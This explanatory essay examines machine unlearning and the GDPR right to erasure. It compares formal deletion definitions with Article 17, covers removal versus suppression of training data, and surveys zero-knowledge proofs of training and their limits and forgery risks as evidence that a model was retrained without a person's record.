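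Cohen and colleagues also found a loophole in the 2020 definition, which let the collector reread its random numbers at any time without counting them as part of its memory. A collector could therefore encrypt everything with those numbers as the key and delete nothing, and its memory would look like noise. They closed the loophole by allowing the collector to read each random number only once.

Deletion-as-control protects individuals but not large groups. If the hospital had trained its model with differential privacy, it could ignore erasure requests from all 10,000 patients and keep a model that works as well as before. Cohen and colleagues accept this for ordinary requests, since the GDPR gives the right to each person separately. They object when a company collected the data without proper consent, because the company would continue to benefit from it.

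### Comparison with Article 17

Article 17 lists the grounds for erasure, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent on which it relied, or the processing was unlawful. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and some research. None of the formal definitions addresses whether a ground or an exception applies. Garg and his co-authors assume that the collector has already decided to honour the request.

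Garg and his colleagues define deletion more strictly than the GDPR does for derived data. They read the regulation as requiring an organisation to delete personal data but not what it has computed from that data. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent also does not make earlier processing unlawful. They object that the result of processing may still contain the data, since some models memorise parts of their training sets.

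For scraped data, however, the definition requires less than Article 17 does, because it covers only what the requester gave the collector. Article 17 covers personal data "concerning him or her", whoever supplied it. If a developer copies a news article about Anna from a website, the article comes from the environment and appears in both runs, so the developer could keep it and still be deletion-compliant. This example is an inference from the two texts. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge the gap and say that formal definitions can capture only data whose ownership the requester can demonstrate. Language models are trained largely on scraped material, so the gap affects many of the people who might ask for erasure.

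The law also takes account of how hard information is to find. After the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that people could ask search engines to remove certain links, Google began hiding those links only in searches for the person's name. Cohen and colleagues note that neither their definition nor earlier ones can express this kind of partial protection.

### When a model counts as personal data

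Researchers often assume that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies to trained models as well as to training data, but lawyers still dispute this. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed the question in Opinion 28/2024. As Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case, partly by assessing how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR, including the right to erasure, does not apply to it.

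The attacks by Gao and colleagues suggest that an authority should not test each version of a model on its own, because two versions may each seem anonymous while comparing them reveals the person whose record the developer deleted. Gao and colleagues did not draw this conclusion about the opinion, which came almost three years after their paper.

Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, lists the remedies in the EDPB opinion for a model trained unlawfully on personal data: a fine, a temporary limit on processing, erasure of some or all of the training data, and, if proportionate, erasure of the model itself. Authorities can order erasure even if nobody has requested it, though Velli (2024) notes that this may be technically complex for AI models. If the developer makes the model anonymous, the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of later use that involves no personal data, according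 to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-sharing app, to delete models it had built from users' photos as well as photos it should not have kept. Cohen and colleagues cite the case as one in which differential privacy should not be a defence.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One provision concerned sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a model despite the developer's precautions. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

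### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against treating removal and suppression as interchangeable. Removal eliminates particular training data's influence on the model. Suppression only makes certain outputs less likely, for example through a filter or further training. A hospital that only filtered its model's outputs would fail the 2020 definition, because its memory would still depend on Anna's record.

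Nobody can find one person's record among a model's parameters and delete it, so the surest method of removal is to retrain the model without that record. Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee with less computation. For instance, the developer can split the training data into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. Each deletion then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. But the developer must set this up before training, so the method doesn't work for an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

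Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters so that the model resembles one retrained without the erased data. Researchers have proved how close the resemblance is for some methods, but nearly all of these were designed for classifiers and similar models. Most methods marketed as unlearning for generative AI are forms of suppression.

Even perfect removal doesn't control what a model can produce. A model that was never trained on Anna's phone number could still generate it from the patterns in other numbers. If a user supplies her age and address, the model might also infer her health from the records of similar people. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and they urge policymakers to judge it as a best effort.

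Developers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the material it should have lost, which reveals little about what remains in the parameters. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, presented in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers rounded each parameter to four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. These methods change the parameters so slightly that they often round to the same values as they would have without unlearning.

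Exact unlearning avoids that failure, but comparing a language model's versions from before and after can still expose the deleted text. In 2025 Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues used the differences between the two versions' predictions to steer the model towards that text, which in some tests doubled the amount they could extract. The attack requires access to the old model. A company can withdraw that access if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it has published the parameters, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

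## Proof of training as evidence that data has been unlearned

Anna has to trust the hospital when it says it has retrained its model without her record, because querying the new model would not prove it. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed how a dishonest provider can fake the expected answers. One method leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that detects queries about the supposedly erased records and answers as if the model had never been trained on them. In tests on image classifiers, the paper's methods passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

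A zero-knowledge proof of training could give Anna better evidence. Garg, Goel and colleagues defined this kind of proof in 2023, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. They had uses other than unlearning in mind, such as defending a lender accused of unfair decisions or a developer accused of stealing a model. Other researchers have applied proofs of training to unlearning.

### What the proof establishes

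The definition treats training as a public procedure C that turns data and random choices into a model:

model = C(data, randomness).

The randomness includes, for example, the order in which the procedure uses the records. The trainer publishes one commitment to the data and randomness, another to the model, and a proof that connects them. The definition has three requirements:

- An honest trainer's proof always passes.
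- A trainer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of passing with any model other than the one C produces from the committed data and randomness.
- The commitments and the proof reveal nothing about the data, the randomness or the model.

The verifier does learn the details of C, such as the number of training steps and how many records each step uses.

### Combining two kinds of proof

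Garg and his co-authors started from two existing techniques, neither of which suited training. Succinct proofs are short and quick to check, but producing one takes at least a thousand times as long as the original computation. They also handle rounding badly, and training with a fixed number of digits requires rounding after every multiplication. "MPC-in-the-head" handles rounding well and produces proofs quickly, but the proofs are as large as the computation.

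MPC stands for multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can see. In a simple version, three parties could hold the number 7 as the shares 2, 9 and −4. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares. In MPC-in-the-head, the trainer plays all the parties in software:

1. The trainer splits the data into shares for 512 imaginary parties and simulates them training the model together.
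2. It commits to a record of everything each party held, sent and received.
3. The verifier picks 64 parties at random, and the trainer opens their records.
4. The verifier checks that these parties followed the rules and that their messages agree.

The shares of the 64 parties that the verifier picks reveal nothing about the data. The simulated protocol gives the right answer unless at least about half the parties break the rules. If that many do, the chance that the verifier picks none of them is at most about 1 in 2⁶⁴.

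The opened records would still be very large, since they include shares of the whole dataset. So the team lets the trainer keep those shares hidden and give a succinct proof that each chosen party added and multiplied correctly. The trainer opens only what the verifier needs to check the other operations, such as rounding and comparing numbers. The proof's size depends on the number of records in the dataset but not on the number of features in each.

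The team tested the method on logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results to predict a yes or no. The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB of data. Producing the proof took about 70 minutes, including roughly an hour to check the shares of the data. Verifying it took less than half a minute. The proof was under 350 MB, less than a tenth the size of the dataset.

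Ordinary training on the same data took about one second, so the proof took about 4,200 times as long. That time excludes a preparatory phase that can run before the data arrives, which the team did not implement and whose share of the proof size they only estimated. The method also changes the training slightly by rounding numbers to a fixed precision and replacing the model's S-shaped curve with three straight lines.

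### From logistic regression to language models

Later systems handle larger models but often prove less. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proves each training step of a neural network and combines the results into one short proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of a language model fixed. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. This does not prove how the model was trained.

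| Source | What the trainer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One pass through the training data | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 70 minutes |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step on 16 examples | Neural network, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step | Add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
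| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on chosen texts | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a single pass through 50,000 images, or 3,125 training steps, would take about 48 days. Llama 3 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as Kaizen's network, and its training text is far larger than any such image collection. Liang and colleagues conclude that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques. Their own method could show that a model no longer predicts Anna's text unusually well, but a model can pass that test without having been retrained.

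Tan, Gascón and colleagues avoid retracing the training steps. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), they prove instead that the finished model w is close to w*, the best possible model for the committed data. They use the bound

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ,

where L is the error that training tries to minimise, ∇L(w) is its slope at w, and λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large weights. If the slope is almost zero, the model must be near the lowest point. The trainer can prove this without knowing w*, and the size of the statement does not depend on the number of training steps. In their tests it was up to 246 times smaller than a statement covering the whole training run.

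The bound requires an error function with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with the penalty has one, but the usual way of training a large language model does not guarantee one. The definition also creates a problem for unlearning, though this is not a finding of the paper. If removing Anna's record moves the best model by less than the proven distance, the hospital's old model could pass as the new one.

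### The argument for verified unlearning

To conclude from a proof of training that the hospital has unlearned Anna's record, she needs five premises:

1. The original committed dataset contained her record.
2. The new committed dataset is the original one without her record.
3. The new model is the result of training on the new dataset.
4. The model in service is the new model.
5. No copy or derivative of the old model remains in use.

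A commitment can establish that Anna's record was in the original dataset if she can link the record to the commitment. A hospital could give each patient a receipt when it collects the data. It would also have to prove that it trained the old model on that dataset, because otherwise it could commit to one dataset and train on another. People whose data a developer scraped from the web have no receipt, and they may not know that the developer holds their data.

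*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to prove the change from the old dataset to the new one. The trainer gives each record a unique identifier and keeps two committed lists of hashes, one for training records and one for deleted records. After a deletion request, the trainer moves the record's hash to the deleted list, updates the model and proves both changes. It must also produce proofs for every later update, because otherwise it could remove Anna's record from one version and restore it in the next.

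*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the committed dataset unchanged and adds a committed bit for each record. The training procedure multiplies each record's contribution by its bit, so a 0 removes that contribution. At each later update, the trainer must combine the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 can never return to 1. The scheme also hides how many records people have deleted, which the lists of hashes reveal. The bits add less than 2% to the size of the computation to be proved.

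Neither scheme fully prevents the same information from returning under another name. A dishonest trainer could invent a user who submits Anna's record again. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside because an honest user might hold an identical record. Wang and colleagues can detect records that affect training almost exactly as the deleted one did. They do not settle what to do with those records, since deleting them could infringe the rights of the people who supplied them.

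The initial weights can also carry the influence of old data. If the hospital begins retraining from weights that it derived from its old model, a valid proof covers only the training after that point, so the verifier must also check where the initial weights came from. Most fine-tuned language models require the same check, because a proof of fine-tuning covers none of the data used to train the base model.

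### Forged retraining

The most serious technical objection is to the claim that the new model results from training on the new dataset. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with or without a given record can lead to the same weights. Each training step averages the effects of a batch of records, and different batches can have almost the same average.

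They demonstrated this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they searched for batches without that image that would change the weights in almost the same way. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights differed by about one part in a million on the paper's distance measure, where 1 would be a large error. A trainer could therefore keep its old model and produce a plausible training log in which the deleted image never appears. Thudi and colleagues concluded that nobody can verify unlearning from the weights alone, and that an auditor has to check the procedure that produced them.

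A proof of training checks the procedure and leaves less room for forgery than a log, because the proof uses exact arithmetic, while someone who repeats a logged training step on different hardware must tolerate small differences in the result. But a trainer who controls the randomness can still cheat. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes such an attack, citing *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024). The trainer retrains on the remaining records but picks batches that imitate the effect of the deleted ones, so the proof is valid even though the model still carries the deleted data's influence.

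The trainer must therefore not choose the randomness. Garg and his co-authors note that the verifier could supply it. Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which produces unpredictable numbers along with a proof that the trainer computed them correctly. Without this function, a cheating trainer with 1,024 records and batches of ten could choose among about 3 × 10²³ possible batches. With it, the trainer has about 103 batches in each pass through the data and chooses none of them. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes forgery much less likely but do not prove that the remaining chance is negligible.

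A trainer's control over randomness matters even when nobody has asked for deletion. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the same data with different random seeds. A trainer could choose among them to reverse up to 13.4% of a reference model's confident predictions and still give a valid proof for the chosen model. They also found that the remedies have drawbacks, since a trainer must retrain for each verifier that insists on supplying its own randomness, and a public source of randomness is another party to trust.

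Independent randomness also connects the proof to the 2020 deletion-compliant learning system, which required the updated model to have the same distribution as one trained without the deleted record. A trainer who picks batches to imitate the old model violates that requirement, because those choices depend on the deleted record. This connection is an inference from the papers.

### The model in service and remaining copies

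Even a perfect proof of retraining would not help Anna if the hospital kept using its old model. A proof of inference can address this by showing that the committed model produced a particular answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs as substantially easier than proofs of training, since producing an answer takes far less computation. But Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, which suggests that proving every chatbot reply would be too slow. A regulator could instead demand proofs for a random sample of past answers, so that the provider could not switch models for the test.

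Cryptography cannot prove that no other copy exists. The hospital could run the old model for a different client, or use its answers to train another model, without committing to either model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot stop a trainer with direct access to the data from secretly passing it on. Auditors can search servers and backups, and the law can penalise anyone who keeps a copy, but neither can mathematically guarantee that no copy remains.

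### Cheaper forms of verification

The dedicated schemes are still far from the scale of language models. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested theirs on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. Wang and colleagues used a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Proving a single step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds, and checking it took 0.2 seconds.

The trainer can reduce the computation by proving that it correctly ran an agreed unlearning procedure that is less demanding than full retraining. Eisenhofer and colleagues' framework allows this, and *ZK-APEX* proposes it for models that clients have adapted to their own data. If the procedure leaves traces of the record, they remain even if the proof is correct.

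Trusted hardware is another option. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that performs unlearning inside a protected part of a processor. The trainer does not have to produce a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

Statistical tests require less from the provider. In *Athena* (2022), users hide a pattern in their data before submitting it, and later test whether the model still responds to it. People who did not do this beforehand cannot use the test. Zhou and colleagues compare the internal activity of the old and new models, and their method was correct in about 95% to 99% of trials. The verifier needs access to the models' internals and must assume that the provider has submitted the model it actually uses.

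### What Garg's group and the law ask for

Garg and the same six co-authors addressed regulation directly in a 2024 talk, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* They listed regulatory efforts including the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and initiatives in Canada and China. They identified three common requirements: high-quality datasets, consistent procedures for making decisions, and privacy. They also wrote "Technical details unspecified" on the slides.

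The talk criticises the usual alternative of having an independent auditor certify a model. Companies pay their own auditors, may not want to show them the model, and change their models often. An auditor can't easily tell whether a company has swapped the certified model for another. In a financial audit, by contrast, everyone sees the same balance sheet that the auditor approved. The group proposes proofs of training and inference that anyone can check, which would link the data to the model and the model to each answer.

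The slides do not mention erasure or unlearning, so the group did not present its proofs as a way to comply with Article 17. The slides end with the claim that zero-knowledge proofs for training "can be practical". The group's experiment supports this for logistic regression, but the later work does not yet support it for large language models.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a cryptographic proof of training or unlearning. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it follows the regulation's data protection principles, and Article 12 requires it to tell people what it has done about their requests, normally within a month. Neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training process and publish a summary of the training content, but a summary would not show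 whether one person's record had been removed.

A company could offer a proof of training voluntarily as part of its evidence. Data protection authorities can already demand access to an organisation's data and equipment, so they may be able to inspect the training records directly. Anna has no such power, but a zero-knowledge proof would let her check the retraining without seeing other patients' records.
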